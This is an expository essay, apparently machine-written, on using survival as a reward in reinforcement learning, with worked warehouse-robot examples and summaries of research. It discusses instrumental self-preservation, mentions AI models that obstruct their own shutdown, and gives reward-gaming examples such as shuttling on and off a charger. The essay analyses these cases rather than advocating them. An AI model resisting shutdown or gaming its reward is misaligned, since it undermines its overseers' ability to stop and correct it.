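# Survival as a reward in reinforcement learning: what it specifies and what it leaves open

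## What it means to reward an agent for staying alive

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error which actions earn a high numerical score. Designers write the rule that sets the score, and they usually base it on a task, such as winning points in a game, walking a distance or giving a correct answer. Some designers also make training depend on whether the agent keeps going, for example on whether a simulated animal has starved, a walking robot has fallen over or a machine still has power. A survival signal is anything in training that depends on the agent's continuing. Designers use these signals for different purposes, and the resulting behaviour depends a good deal on how they build the signal into training.

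### A robot and its charger

For example, a delivery robot might work in a warehouse with one charger. Its battery holds 25 units and loses one at every time step. Carrying a parcel to the door takes four steps. A detour to the charger also takes four, and the charger refills the battery as soon as the robot arrives. The working day lasts 1,000 steps.

The state is everything about the present situation that affects what happens next, which here means the robot's position, its load, its battery level and the time of day. An action is a choice available to the robot at a step, such as moving, picking up a parcel or staying put. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. A simple example is "go to the charger whenever nine units remain". After each action, the robot enters a new state and receives a reward, which is a single number. An episode is one complete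 run, in this case one day. Termination is the end of an episode, after which no further reward counts. In the warehouse, it comes early if the battery reaches zero.

The quantity that the learning algorithm tries to raise is the return, the sum of the rewards in an episode:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Here r₀ is the reward at the first step, r₁ the reward at the next, and so on. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, multiplies each reward once for every step before it, so later rewards count less. The algorithm runs many episodes and shifts the policy towards actions that were followed by high returns. Death in training therefore only ends an episode. After the battery runs flat, the next episode starts with a full battery and a slightly different policy.

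The discount factor γ strongly affects how much return an agent loses by dying. Suppose the robot earns one point for every step on which it still has charge. A robot that never visits the charger lasts 25 steps. With γ = 0.9 its return is about 9.3, against 10 for a robot that runs all day, so running flat reduces its return by 7 percent. With γ = 0.99 the returns are about 22 and 100, so running flat at the same step reduces its return by 78 percent.

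Yoshida (2016), in *On Reward Function for Survival*, simulated a simpler version of this robot. The agent lives on a grid of nine squares and has a battery, on a scale from 0 to 100, that loses one point each step and gains five when the agent eats the right object. The agent starts with no information about which of two objects is food, and it must eat every fifth step on average to maintain its battery level. Yoshida also points out that many studies derive their algorithms from the discounted sum of rewards but then judge the agent by its total or average reward.

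### How survival enters training

The direct way to reward an agent for staying alive is a survival reward, whose value depends on whether, or how probably, the agent stays alive. The simplest version, usually called an alive bonus, gives a robot one point for each step with charge in its battery. A designer can also grade the reward by danger, so that the robot earns less at five units of charge than at twenty, even though it is still running at both levels. Yoshida's reward, the logarithm of the probability of surviving the next step, is graded in this way. Grading gives the algorithm information about survival at every step rather than only when the agent dies.

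Survival can also matter when the designer does not reward it directly. Suppose a robot earns one point per parcel and nothing else. It delivers six parcels and stops if it never charges, but delivers 200 in the day if it charges after every four. Training will favour charging, because a flat battery prevents every later delivery. Survival matters here through termination, because ending the episode has the same effect on the return as a reward of zero on every step that would have followed. The pressure to survive therefore depends on how much reward those steps would have earned. Running flat lowers the score only slightly if they would have earned little, and raises it if they would have earned negative rewards.

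Selection by survival needs no numerical reward. The designer starts a hundred robots with a hundred different policies, waits until the end of the day, copies the policies of the robots that still have charge (with small random changes) and discards the rest. After enough rounds, most robots in the warehouse have policies that make them charge in time. The method uses only whether each robot lasted and assigns no credit to particular actions. Yoshida cites the "Cyber Rodents" of Kenji Doya and Eiji Uchibe, robots with the hardware for something similar. They recharge by touching battery packs and carry wireless modules that make software evolution of their control programs possible.

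Nothing stops a designer from combining all of these.

### Machines that kept themselves going

The idea is older than reinforcement learning. The British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby, who completed his homeostat in 1948, defined survival by a handful of "essential variables" such as blood pressure. An animal stays alive as long as these remain within limits that depend on its species. His machine imitated this with four interacting magnets. Whenever a magnet swung too far from its centre, a switch moved to another random set of electrical connections, repeating until one set held the magnets steady. This is close to selection by survival inside a single machine, since the homeostat discards unstable settings and keeps stable ones without computing a score. The neurophysiologist W. Grey Walter built robot tortoises a little later, in 1949 according to Holland's *The first biologically inspired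 robots*. Walter (1953), in *The Design of M. Speculatrix*, lists two receptors, one for light and one for touch, and neither measures the battery's charge. A tortoise normally swerved away from bright light. When the battery ran low, the motor behind the swerve could lack the power to work, and the tortoise carried on into its brightly lit hutch, where it recharged. Photographs held by the University of the West of England show one of them, Elsie, going in. In 1962 the psychologist Masanao Toda published his fungus-eater, an imagined robot that mines uranium on a distant planet and runs on a fungus it has to gather there. Roboticists were still drawing on the idea three decades later, when Pfeifer (1994) named a family of real robots "New Fungus Eaters" after it.

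### Survival as the end and survival as a means

Toda's robot is useful here because its pay-off does not directly reward staying alive. *Optimal Strategies and Human Behavior in Fungus-Eater Game 4* (Nakahara and Toda, 1964) gives exact rules for one version. At each choice point the robot takes one of two paths. With probability f one of the paths has a fungus, and with probability u one has a unit of uranium, but never the same path. Each move uses up one unit of the fungus store, and each fungus adds a units. Play ends when the store is empty or, at the latest, on a fixed final day. The pay-off is proportional to the uranium collected by then, so survival matters only because the robot can't collect more after play ends. The robot has a real decision to make only when one path has a fungus and the other has uranium.

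Consider a robot with x units in store that needs exactly one more fungus to last until the final day. The equations in Nakahara and Toda's analysis make fungus the better choice when

u(a − 1)(1 − f)ˣ⁻¹ > 1 − u.

The left side is the uranium that the robot can expect to lose by starving, multiplied by the chance of meeting no more fungus before its store runs out. The right side is the uranium it gives up by eating now instead of later, which is one certain unit minus the u units it would give up on average for a later meal. With illustrative values of u = 0.5, f = 0.2 and a = 10, a robot that needs one more meal to survive should take the fungus if its store will last 10 steps or fewer. If the store will last 11 steps or more, it should pass up this certain meal and take the uranium. Nakahara and Toda show that once the store is large enough to last until the final day, giving up uranium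 for fungus is always a mistake.

This is instrumental self-preservation, which means avoiding the end because continuing helps with some other goal. The incentive is strong when much of the goal lies ahead and disappears when continuing no longer helps. A fungus-eater that earned a point for every step it survived would instead take the fungus, whether its store was eleven or fifty, until it was certain to reach the final day. Wawerla, who tested a task-switching method on Toda's robot, also treated survival as instrumental and scored the robot's decisions by economic success, where biologists commonly use reproductive success.

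The two rewards also favor different actions for the warehouse robot near closing time. Suppose six steps of the day remain and the battery holds five units. The robot can deliver one more parcel and run out of power one step before the end, or it can drive to the charger and deliver nothing. Under one point per parcel, delivering scores 1 and charging scores 0. Under one point per step, delivering scores 5 and charging scores 6. Earlier in the day, the two rewards may well produce robots that behave identically, since both have reason to charge. Seeing an agent keep itself running is therefore weak evidence about why it does so, and the same is true of AI models that obstruct their own shutdown. Cases where staying on and doing the task require different actions are more informative.

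### What a reward specifies

A reward rule, a discount factor and a termination rule together determine every policy's expected return. These returns rank the policies, and the reward specifies only that ranking. Doubling every reward, for example, changes the returns but not the ranking. When two policies have the same expected return, the reward leaves the choice between them open.

Four policies for the warehouse robot make this concrete. The scores are for one full day, with no discounting and no accidents.

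| Policy | One point per step | One point per parcel | Kept by selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never charges | 25 | 6 | No |
| Charges after every four parcels | 1,000 | 200 | Yes |
| Charges after every five parcels | 1,000 | 209 | Yes |
| Stays on the charger all day | 1,000 | 0 | Yes |

The alive bonus only separates the robot that never charges from the other three. It gives the same 1,000 points for a day's work as for a day on the charger. Training will still produce a particular policy, but which one depends on factors outside the reward, such as the policy that training started from, the actions the robot happened to try, and the details of the algorithm. I would not expect these to favour work, since staying on the charger is much simpler to learn than a delivery round. Selection by survival also fails to distinguish a robot that works from one that stays on the charger if both survive.

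The parcel reward ranks all four policies, with staying on the charger last, below running flat after six parcels. It also ranks charging after five parcels above charging after four, although the robot then reaches the charger with one unit left instead of five. The thin margin is harmless as long as nothing goes wrong. But if a blocked aisle sometimes adds two steps to the trip, the robot will sometimes run flat before it reaches the charger. The alive bonus, which was neutral between these two policies, then favours charging after four. Under the parcel reward, the better policy depends on whether nine extra parcels outweigh the chance of losing the rest of the day. What a survival signal leaves open therefore depends on both the signal and the environment.

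The decision rule in Nakahara and Toda's solution compares the uranium expected from the two paths. Where the amounts are equal, it marks the robot as indifferent, meaning either choice is optimal.

A reward can also rank policies clearly but in the wrong order. Yoshida raises this problem with earlier work on survival, saying that almost all of it relied on hand-crafted rewards that did not guarantee survival behaviour. For example, if a designer tries to teach a robot to recharge by giving it one point per visit to the charger, the robot earns the highest return by shuttling on and off the charger all day.

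### Three views and the questions between them

One view is that survival is the basic reward of an autonomous agent, because an animal or a robot on its own must stay alive to do anything else. Another is that survival is only an aid in training for some other task, as when a bonus for staying upright gives a simulated walker time to learn to walk. A third is that continued operation should carry no reward, because an agent that has learned to keep going may get in the way of people who need to stop it.

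Much of the disagreement concerns three questions. The first is whether "survive" defines a single quantity to maximise, since a count of steps, a discounted sum and the probability of lasting the day can rank the same policies differently. The second is whether an agent can earn the reward without actually surviving, as a robot could if its battery gauge stuck at full. The third is whether pressure to survive leads an agent to neglect its task, as a robot would if it stayed on its charger.

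## The view that survival is the basic reward of an autonomous agent

Yoshida argues that hand-made rewards may work well in simple tasks, but that a badly made one may cause serious problems once an agent learns over long periods from large amounts of data. A designer who watches a robot for an afternoon can rewrite its reward if it starts repeatedly driving on and off the charger, but nobody can do this for a machine that learns alone for months. If the goal is an agent that stays alive, Yoshida would derive the reward from that goal.

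A second argument comes from animals, whose rewards nobody designed. *Where Do Rewards Come From?* (Singh, Lewis and Barto, 2009) treats an animal's primary rewards as products of evolution, hard-wired because they mattered for reproductive success. Eating is rewarding because ancestors who found it rewarding left more descendants. By this argument, an artificial agent that has to fend for itself would need rewards with a similar basis. But evolution selects for reproduction, and survival matters only so far as it leads to offspring. Some salmon, for example, die after spawning. The distinction matters much less for a warehouse robot, which has no offspring.

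### From an alive flag to a reward

Yoshida's derivation starts without a reward. A flag, Aₜ, is 1 if the agent is alive at step t and 0 if it is dead. As with Ashby's essential variables, survival depends on keeping quantities such as energy and water within limits, here called the viability zone. Yoshida makes the edge of this zone gradual by giving each state its own probability of surviving the next step, P(Aₜ₊₁ = 1 | sₜ), which is always above zero. This allows the reward to be graded by danger. The hazard is one minus the survival probability.

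The goal is to make it as likely as possible that every flag up to a final step T equals 1. Along a single trajectory, meaning one full sequence of states, observations and actions, the probability of this is a product:

P(alive throughout | trajectory) = P(A₁ = 1 | s₀) × P(A₂ = 1 | s₁) × …

An agent that has a 0.9 probability of surviving each of three steps has a 0.729 probability of surviving all three. Reinforcement learning adds rewards, and logarithms turn this product into a sum. The natural logarithm of 0.9 is about −0.105, and three of these add up to about −0.316, which is the logarithm of 0.729.

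A policy doesn't fix the trajectory, however, because chance also plays a part. The true survival probability is an average of such products over all the trajectories that the policy might produce, and the logarithm of an average is not the average of the logarithms. Yoshida deals with this by using a variational lower bound, a standard device in machine learning that replaces a quantity that is hard to maximise with a simpler one that never exceeds it. He introduces a second probability distribution over trajectories, Q, and splits the log survival probability into two parts:

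log P(alive throughout | π) = B + KL

B = E_Q[ log P(alive throughout | τ) − log( Q(τ) / P(τ | π) ) ]

Here π is the policy, τ is a trajectory and E_Q is the average over trajectories drawn from Q. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much Q differs from the distribution of trajectories that π produces when the agent survives. The divergence is never negative, so B cannot exceed the log survival probability.

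The first term of B is higher when Q favours trajectories that the agent is likely to survive. The second term is a penalty for departing from what the current policy does. Yoshida allows only those Q that some policy could bring about in the same environment, so Q can involve different actions but not better luck. His algorithm finds the Q with the highest B, adopts the policy behind it and starts again. Immediately after each change of policy, Q(τ) and P(τ | π) are equal, the logarithm of their ratio is zero and the penalty disappears. This leaves

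B = E_π[ log P(A₁ = 1 | s₀) + log P(A₂ = 1 | s₁) + … ]

which is an ordinary undiscounted return for the reward

rₜ = log P(Aₜ₊₁ = 1 | sₜ).

The alternating algorithm needs a model of the environment. An agent without one can apply a standard learning algorithm directly to this return, but this raises the lower bound, which may be less than the log of the true survival probability.

The log-survival reward is zero when the next step is perfectly safe, −0.01 at a hazard of 1 percent, −0.69 at 50 percent and −4.6 at 99 percent. For small hazards it is almost exactly the hazard with a minus sign. Nothing earns a positive reward, not even food, which helps only by making later steps safer. (A reward that never rises above zero needs care when death ends the episode.)

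### Testing the log-survival reward

Yoshida tested the reward on his nine-square grid, where the agent recharges its battery by eating food. Survival is most likely at a battery level E of 60, and the probability of surviving the next step is

exp{ −(E − 60)² / 1000 }.

The other object on the grid is a poison, and eating it halves this probability. The formula gives the following values for an agent that has not eaten it.

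| Battery level | Chance of surviving the next step | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 100% | 0 |
| 50 or 70 | 90% | −0.1 |
| 40 or 80 | 67% | −0.4 |
| 20 or 100 | 20% | −1.6 |
| 0 | 3% | −3.6 |

A full battery is as dangerous as a battery level of 20, so the agent can't simply eat as much as possible. Poison lowers the reward by a further 0.69, about as much as a battery level 26 points from the ideal.

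The learner used Sarsa(λ), a standard algorithm that keeps a table of estimated returns for each observation and action and updates the table after every step. It received the battery level only as one of 20 coarse bands, and it chose a random action on about one step in a hundred. Each episode began at level 60 and ended when the agent died. After every 1,000 episodes, Yoshida froze the learner and measured its median lifetime over 1,000 test episodes.

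The median lifetime grew during training. An agent that acted at random survived no more than 25 steps. The trained agent received no reward for eating, but it ate more food as training went on, kept its battery around 60, and ate no poison in the median test episode.

Yoshida's experiment shows that an agent can learn to survive from the log-survival reward. It doesn't show that this reward is better than a simpler one, because Yoshida compared the learner only with random action. An alive bonus might have worked just as well on a grid of this size. Also, the derivation has no discounting, but the learner used a discount factor of 0.95, which reduces a reward 50 steps away to about 8 percent of its value.

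A more basic objection is that Yoshida chose the survival formula by hand. The ideal level of 60 and the divisor of 1,000 are design decisions, much like the numbers in a hand-made reward. He replies that a survival probability has an explicit meaning and might be obtained through evolution. The explicit meaning is an advantage because a designer could compare the formula with how often agents die at each battery level. But collecting that data requires many deaths, which is fine in simulation but expensive with robots.

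### Drive reduction

Without poison, the reward in Yoshida's grid is −(E − 60)²/1000, a penalty that grows as E moves away from the ideal level of 60. Psychologists have long linked reward to distance from such a level. In Clark Hull's drive theory, as summarised in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning* (Singh, Lewis and colleagues, 2010), bodily needs such as hunger and thirst produce drives, and behaviour that reduces a drive is reinforced.

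Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, turned this idea, which they had first put into reinforcement-learning terms in 2011, into a full theory. They describe an animal's internal state H by variables h₁, h₂ and so on, such as glucose level and body temperature. Each has an ideal value, marked with a star. The drive is the distance from the ideal state:

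D(H) = ( |h₁* − h₁|ⁿ + |h₂* − h₂|ⁿ + … )^(1/m)

The reward for an outcome is the resulting fall in the drive:

rₜ = D(Hₜ) − D(Hₜ₊₁)

The exponents m and n control how the reward depends on need. Keramati and Gutkin assume n > m > 1, which makes food more rewarding to a hungrier animal. With n = 4 and m = 2, for example, the drive for a single variable is the square of its distance from the ideal. A meal that moves an animal from ten units below its ideal to five units below gives a reward of 100 − 25 = 75, and a second meal of the same size gives only 25.

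The theory also explains why animals act before a need arises. In an earlier experiment that Keramati and Gutkin describe, experimenters gave animals a distinctive cue each day and then injected them with ethanol, which lowers body temperature. The drop in temperature gradually disappeared over eight days. On the ninth day the experimenters gave the cue without the ethanol, and the animals' temperature rose above normal, so the cue alone was triggering a warming response. Keramati and Gutkin gave simulated agents a choice between starting such a response at the cue and doing nothing. The agents learned to start it because it reduced the later deviation in temperature and therefore the punishment. Drive reduction can thus reproduce the pattern, though other learning rules might too.

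The theory's central mathematical result is that, with a discount factor below 1, maximising the discounted sum of these rewards is the same as minimising the discounted sum of deviations from the ideal. The proof is short when time moves in steps. Each drive after the first appears twice in the return, once with a minus sign when the agent arrives at it and once with a plus sign, discounted one step further, when the agent leaves it. Collecting terms gives

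G = D₀ − (1 − γ)(D₁ + γD₂ + γ²D₃ + …).

The return is the starting drive D₀ minus a weighted average of all future drives, with weights (1 − γ), (1 − γ)γ, (1 − γ)γ² and so on, which add up to 1. The agent can't change D₀, so it can raise the return only by lowering the later drives.

The result requires discounting. If γ equals 1, every drive between the first and the last cancels out, so an agent that lets its temperature swing dangerously and then recovers would score the same as one that stayed comfortable throughout. Keramati and Gutkin offer this as a reason why animals discount the future.

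The formula has no term for death, however, so if rewards stop when the agent dies, dying can give the same return as surviving. Suppose a robot's ideal battery level is 60 and its drive is the distance from that level. At level 50 the drive is 10. If the robot stays at 50 forever, each later reward is 10 − 10 = 0. If it dies at 50, its later rewards also add up to 0.

Dying can even score higher than surviving. Suppose the robot at 50 has to drop to 40 for one step before returning to 50 for good. With γ = 0.9 it receives −10 and then 0.9 × 10 = 9, a total of −1, whereas dying at once would have given 0. In general, surviving scores higher than dying only if the robot expects its future drives to be lower, on weighted average, than its present one. A robot already at its ideal level can't meet that condition, so driving off a loading dock would not lower its expected total.

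Slow starvation is different, because the robot is penalised for every unit of charge it loses. Drive reduction therefore gives some protection against running flat, but it doesn't protect against sudden death from a healthy state. The log-survival reward does penalise the risk of sudden death, if the state shows the danger. A designer could repair drive reduction by assigning the death state a large drive, say 100, so that dying at level 50 would bring a penalty of 90 points. But the designer would have to choose that number, which brings back the hand-made rewards that this view is meant to avoid.

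An agent can also keep its internal variables near their ideals and still behave in an unhealthy way. *Continuous Homeostatic Reinforcement Learning for Self-Regulated Autonomous Agents* (2021) lists cocaine addiction, risk aversion and alcohol tolerance among the behaviours the theory has been used to model.

### When the best reward for survival is something else

Suppose a designer accepts that survival is what ultimately matters. It doesn't follow that survival should be the reward. Singh, Lewis and Barto separate the two questions by defining an optimal reward. A fitness function F gives a score to an agent's whole life, and the optimal reward is the one that leads a learning agent to the highest expected score:

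r* = argmax_r E[ F(h) ]

Here h is the history of an agent that learns with reward r in an environment drawn at random from some set. During its life, the agent searches for a policy that earns more reward. Evolution, or a designer, searches across many lives for a reward that produces more fitness. Fitness itself is one of the candidate rewards, so the optimal reward produces at least as much fitness as rewarding fitness directly, and may produce more.

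In the hunger-thirst experiment, an agent moves around a grid of 36 squares, which walls divide into four rooms. One corner has food and another has water. The agent is hungry except for one step after each meal, and every step without hunger adds one to its fitness. Drinking adds nothing to fitness, but a thirsty agent can't eat, and after a drink thirst returns with a probability of 0.1 at each step. The positions of food and water change between lives, so the agent has to learn them again in each life.

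Singh and colleagues tried 3,240 rewards over lifetimes of 75,000 steps. Each reward assigned a number between −1 and 1 to every combination of hunger and thirst. The best one was:

| | Thirsty | Not thirsty |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry | −0.05 | −0.01 |
| Not hungry | 1.0 | 0.5 |

The agent is hungry nearly all the time, so the top row has the most influence. It amounts to a penalty of 0.04 for thirst, even though thirst has no direct effect on fitness. Every reward that outperformed the best fitness-based reward also penalised thirst, and performance peaked at this value. Some other rewards kept the agent free of thirst far more often, but they made drinking so attractive that the agent didn't eat often enough.

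The 2010 paper gives a more dramatic example, in which a simulated bird lives on a three-by-three grid of corridors and eats worms that appear at the corridor ends. It can't see a worm until it reaches the same square, and each new worm appears at a different end from the last. The bird plans with a learned model that predicts where food will be from the current observation alone, which isn't enough information. These are the average numbers of worms eaten in 10,000 steps.

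| Reward | Worms eaten |
|---|---|
| One point for eating | 1.1 |
| None (random movement) | 60.5 |
| Best reward found | 408.7 |

When rewarded only for eating, the bird usually got stuck because its model predicted food where it had found food before. The best reward weighted eating at 0.147 and actions the bird had not taken recently in its current position at 0.989. This reward kept the bird searching the corridors despite its bad model. Singh and colleagues conclude that a major function of such rewards is to compensate for an agent's limitations, including a short life or poor information.

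An agent without those limitations would need no such help. Singh and colleagues quote Samuelson and Swinkels, who argue that if an agent fully understood how the world works, a desire to maximise its number of descendants would serve it better than desires for food and sex. The same should hold for a desire to survive. A reward for surviving makes most sense for an agent that has a long time to learn and perceives its situation well, and less sense for a robot that must find its charger before its first battery runs out. Yoshida partly concedes this, saying his reward may not be the best one for learning efficiently.

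None of these agents can die, since each lives for a fixed time, and fitness is the number of meals eaten. The argument still applies if F measures how long an agent lives, but the experiments don't test that case. Death would probably make the choice of reward matter more, because an agent that learns too slowly would die before it could learn more.

A designer might try to do better by rewarding each state according to how good it is in the long run. Dabney and Barto (2010) tried this in *Gradient Ascent Critic Optimization*, using a grid of three rooms with one goal. They calculated the optimal value of every state, meaning the highest return the agent could expect from there, and used those values as rewards. The agent did no better than with random negative rewards. It spent most of its time at a square that was not the goal, which suggests that it had found a loop of states with positive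 reward and preferred the loop to the goal. A robot rewarded at every step for its long-term prospects of survival might similarly stay in a promising position, collecting reward without ever recharging.

Dabney and Barto also found a good reward without trying thousands of them. They calculated how small changes in the reward would affect fitness over a single lifetime and adjusted the reward accordingly. In the hunger-thirst grid, this took over 100 lifetimes but only minutes of computing, and the resulting reward was almost as good as the one from the exhaustive search.

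These results strongly support survival as the standard for judging rewards, but support it less strongly as the reward itself. Defenders of the view can accept this and still call survival basic, but they then need some process that derives more useful everyday rewards from survival.

### Rewards that change across generations

*Continuously evolving rewards in an open-ended environment* (Bailey, 2025) simulates a process of this kind. Its creatures, called Ents, live in a three-dimensional world with plants that grow from light. They eat, age, reproduce in pairs, starve if they run out of energy, and live for at most about 200 simulated seconds. They all share one policy, which keeps learning throughout the experiment. The run ends if the population dies out.

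An Ent's reward at each step is a weighted sum of the food it eats, the offspring it produces, the pain it suffers and changes in its stock of four "currencies". One of these, coins, is useless, but Bailey set the initial weight for collecting a coin at 0.3, the same as for a unit of food, so the Ents learned to collect them.

An algorithm called RULE (Reward Updating through Learning and Expectation) changes every weight except the one for pain, which stays fixed. Each Ent inherits from its mother both its weights and the amount of reward of each type to expect by a given age. When the Ent becomes a mother, RULE compares the rewards the Ent has received with those expected. If the Ent has received more reward from coins than expected, its offspring inherit a slightly higher weight for coins and a higher expectation, and if it has received less, both go down.

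On its own, this rule only encourages offspring to behave like their mothers. An Ent that collects many coins passes on a stronger taste for coins. Differences in reproduction correct this, because Ents that waste time on coins have fewer offspring to inherit that taste. Selection by survival therefore does much to determine which tastes persist, even though each Ent learns from a numerical reward.

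Bailey tested this by steadily increasing the supply of coins. In a preliminary experiment with a fixed policy, populations coped with up to 30 coins every ten seconds and always collapsed at 50 or more. In the main experiment the supply started at 10 and passed 100 by the halfway point. The table shows how many populations survived.

| Condition | Slower increase in coins | Faster increase in coins |
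|---|---|---|
| Fixed policy | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Learning, fixed weights | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Learning and genetic evolution, fixed weights | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Learning with RULE | 8 of 10 | 10 of 12 |
| Learning with RULE and genetic evolution | 9 of 12 | 0 of 12 |

Learning with fixed weights delayed the collapse, but the Ents kept collecting coins because coins still earned reward. Under RULE, the average weight for coins in surviving populations fell from 0.3 to about 0.03 or 0.04. The Ents still picked up nearby coins but no longer neglected food to collect them.

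Bailey then changed what the coins did. When they acted as vitamins, adding energy and making reproduction more likely, their weight rose to the maximum of 1 and all 12 populations survived. When they acted as a weak poison and the supply grew slowly, the weight fell to about 0.01 and 9 of 12 populations survived. With a stronger poison and a faster-growing supply, all 12 died before their rewards could adapt. The process can therefore correct a harmful reward, but only if the harm builds up slowly enough for new generations to be born.

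Bailey describes the Ents as adjusting their rewards to avoid extinction without explicit encouragement to survive. This is true of the population, whose persistence earns no reward, but less true of each Ent, because the fixed pain term includes a penalty of −1 for dying before its maximum lifespan. The experiment shows that other rewards can adapt around a fixed survival reward, but not that they would adapt equally well without one.

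The run with genetic evolution and slower growth in coins also shows that descendants can thrive while individuals live shorter lives. The average maximum lifespan set by the genes fell from 200 seconds to 118, and body mass fell by almost half. These smaller, shorter-lived Ents formed the largest populations in the study and eventually collected almost every coin. The population did very well, but a reward for individual lifetime would have scored its shorter-lived members lower. Anyone who bases a survival reward on biology has to decide whether it should serve individuals or their descendants, and evolution does not particularly favor long individual lives.

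### Avoiding surprise, and doing without reward

Some researchers also want an agent that keeps itself going but don't reward survival. One alternative is to reward the agent for avoiding surprise. In information theory, the surprise of a state is the negative logarithm of its probability, so rare states are more surprising than common ones. Keramati and Gutkin point out that the drive can also be read as surprise, with D(H) = −ln p(H). For example, a dangerous fever is more surprising than a normal body temperature because it is rarer for the animal's species.

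Berseth and colleagues developed a method on this basis, surprise-minimising reinforcement learning, in *SMiRL* (2019). They argue that realistic environments, unlike simple simulated ones, tend to become more disordered if the agent does nothing, so keeping events predictable takes effective and coordinated action. For example, a warehouse robot rewarded only for familiar situations would have to keep its battery charged and its aisles clear to prevent unfamiliar ones. The method can work with no other reward, and adding its reward to a task reward can improve learning where a catastrophe would also be a surprise.

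Yoshida had to write down a survival probability, and surprise minimisation is attractive to a designer who can't do that. But familiar states are not always safe. If a robot estimates probabilities from its own experience and has spent most of its life at a battery level of 20, then 20 is unsurprising and a full charge is surprising. The argument also depends on the environment being unstable. In a warehouse where nothing changes, a robot can avoid surprise by standing still until its battery runs out, unless the falling charge counts as surprising.

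Berseth and colleagues, who train agents to minimise surprise, acknowledge that including or leaving out a type of observation changes how surprised the agent will be, and so strongly affects its behaviour. For example, a robot whose state leaves out the battery gauge would lose the warning that its charge is running low. They also say that estimating and minimising surprise over long sequences remains difficult, which is a serious limitation for an agent meant to run for months.

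The Self-Preserving Agent, proposed in 2022, uses no reward. This removes the risk of choosing the wrong reward, but another part of the design still has to make the agent favour actions that help it survive.

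## The view that survival is only an aid in training for another task

Robot engineers often use a survival signal, such as a reward for staying upright, to help a machine learn another task, such as walking or carrying things. On this view, the signal is worth having only while it improves performance on that task, and a designer can shrink or drop it when it stops helping.

The practical case for using survival as a training aid is strong. A program can easily detect a fall by checking whether a walker's trunk has dropped below a certain height, whereas a good gait is hard to put into a formula. An untrained walker moves its joints at random and falls in almost every episode, so the algorithm can learn from falls at once, while a reward for reaching a distant door may not appear for thousands of episodes. Avoiding falls also rules out most of what an untrained walker does. Ending the episode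 at a fall saves the time the simulator would otherwise spend on a fallen robot.

### From pole balancing to walking robots

The approach goes back to BOXES, a 1968 program by Donald Michie and R. A. Chambers that learned to balance a pole hinged to a cart on a short track by pushing the cart left or right. According to the University of New South Wales web page *BOXES*, the program was one of the first examples of reinforcement learning. It divided the possible positions and speeds of the cart and pole into regions, the "boxes". For each box it recorded how long the pole had stayed up after a push to the left and after a push to the right, and it came to favour the direction with the longer record. These estimates of lifetime, the number of steps before failure, were the only information it had about good balancing.

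Barto, Sutton and Anderson (1983), in *Neuronlike adaptive elements that can solve difficult learning control problems*, gave the same task to a system of two simple neuron-like units. The system's only external feedback was a failure signal when the pole fell too far or the cart hit the end of the track. Many pushes come before a fall, so the signal alone doesn't show which pushes caused the fall. One unit therefore learned to predict failure, and changes in its prediction gave the other unit immediate feedback on each push.

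A failure signal of this kind favors later failure over earlier failure only if future rewards are discounted. If failure at step k gives a reward of −1 and all other rewards are zero, the return is −γᵏ. With γ = 0.95, the return is −0.60 for a failure 10 steps ahead and −0.006 for one 100 steps ahead, so the agent gains by postponing failure. With γ = 1, every run that ends in failure has a return of −1, however long it lasted.

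Moazami and Doerschuk (2020), in *Modeling Survival in model-based Reinforcement Learning*, used no learned reward function and taught their program only which states to avoid. After each failure, the program gives the last few states a danger value, which is 1 at the failure and shrinks by a constant factor for each step before it. Earlier states get zero. One neural network learns these values, and others predict the next state for each possible action. The program then takes the action predicted to lead to the least dangerous state. On CartPole, a standard simulation of the pole and cart, the program learned in fewer steps than several common algorithms. But those algorithms had no model of the environment, so the predictions of the next state, rather than the danger values, may explain the difference.

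These danger values come from actual failures, unlike Yoshida's hand-written survival formula, but they can't be used to rank two safe actions. That doesn't matter in pole balancing, where keeping the pole up is the whole task, but a walking robot that only avoids danger has no incentive to go anywhere.

An experiment with Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, suggests how much an alive bonus can teach by itself. In *Discriminator-Actor-Critic*, Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) trained an agent with the same positive reward at every step, whatever it did. Because an episode ends when the robot falls, the agent could raise its return only by staying up. It scored around 1,000, about a third of an expert's score, and did better than a policy trained to copy an expert's actions directly.

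That result supports the engineer's case, but Hopper's standard score itself includes one point for every step the robot stays upright. An episode lasts at most 1,000 steps, so a robot that stood still throughout would also score about 1,000. The agent had probably learned to stay upright but very little about hopping.

Humanoid robots can stay upright and follow commands with many different gaits, so training for these abilities leaves the choice of gait open. In *HuMBLE*, Zhang, Kang and colleagues (2026) used recordings of human movement to guide that choice in walking controllers for three humanoids, including two versions of Boston Dynamics' Atlas. They note that controllers optimised for following commands and recovering from disturbances tend to produce mechanical gaits. Their method first trains a policy to imitate the recordings, then distils it into a smaller policy that needs only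 the robot's own sensor readings and a steering command. More reinforcement learning then extends the range of commands and makes the policy more robust. For comparison, they trained a controller with no human data. The two were comparable in robustness and responsiveness, but the one trained on human movement coordinated its arms and legs better and rolled its feet from heel to toe.

### How a constant bonus changes the task

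An alive bonus of c points per step adds c times the number of steps in the episode to the return. If every episode has the same length, this amount is the same for every policy and doesn't change their ranking. But if the agent's actions affect the episode's length, the agent has a reason to make it longer when c is positive and shorter when c is negative.

Suppose the warehouse robot has one parcel to deliver, worth 10 points. The door is 20 steps away, and the edge of a loading dock is two. An episode ends when the robot delivers the parcel, when it drives off the dock, or after 100 steps. The table gives the undiscounted return for four outcomes.

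| Outcome | No step reward | +1 per step | −1 per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drives off the dock at step 2 | 0 | 2 | −2 |
| Delivers at step 20 | 10 | 30 | −10 |
| Delivers at step 100 | 10 | 110 | −90 |
| Never delivers | 0 | 100 | −100 |

With the bonus, a robot that circles the warehouse until time runs out scores 100, while one that delivers promptly scores 30. The best policy is to wait beside the door and deliver at the last possible step. If the parcel were worth more than 80 points, prompt delivery would score higher than never delivering, but without discounting, waiting to deliver would still score higher, however much the parcel was worth.

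Discounting helps if the bonus is small enough. Consider a robot that is about to deliver a parcel worth B points. Delivering now earns c + B, and waiting one step first earns c + γ(c + B). Delivering now is better when

c < B(1 − γ)/γ.

For B = 10 and γ = 0.99, the bonus must be below about 0.1 per step, so a bonus of +1, chosen as a round number, would be about ten times too high.

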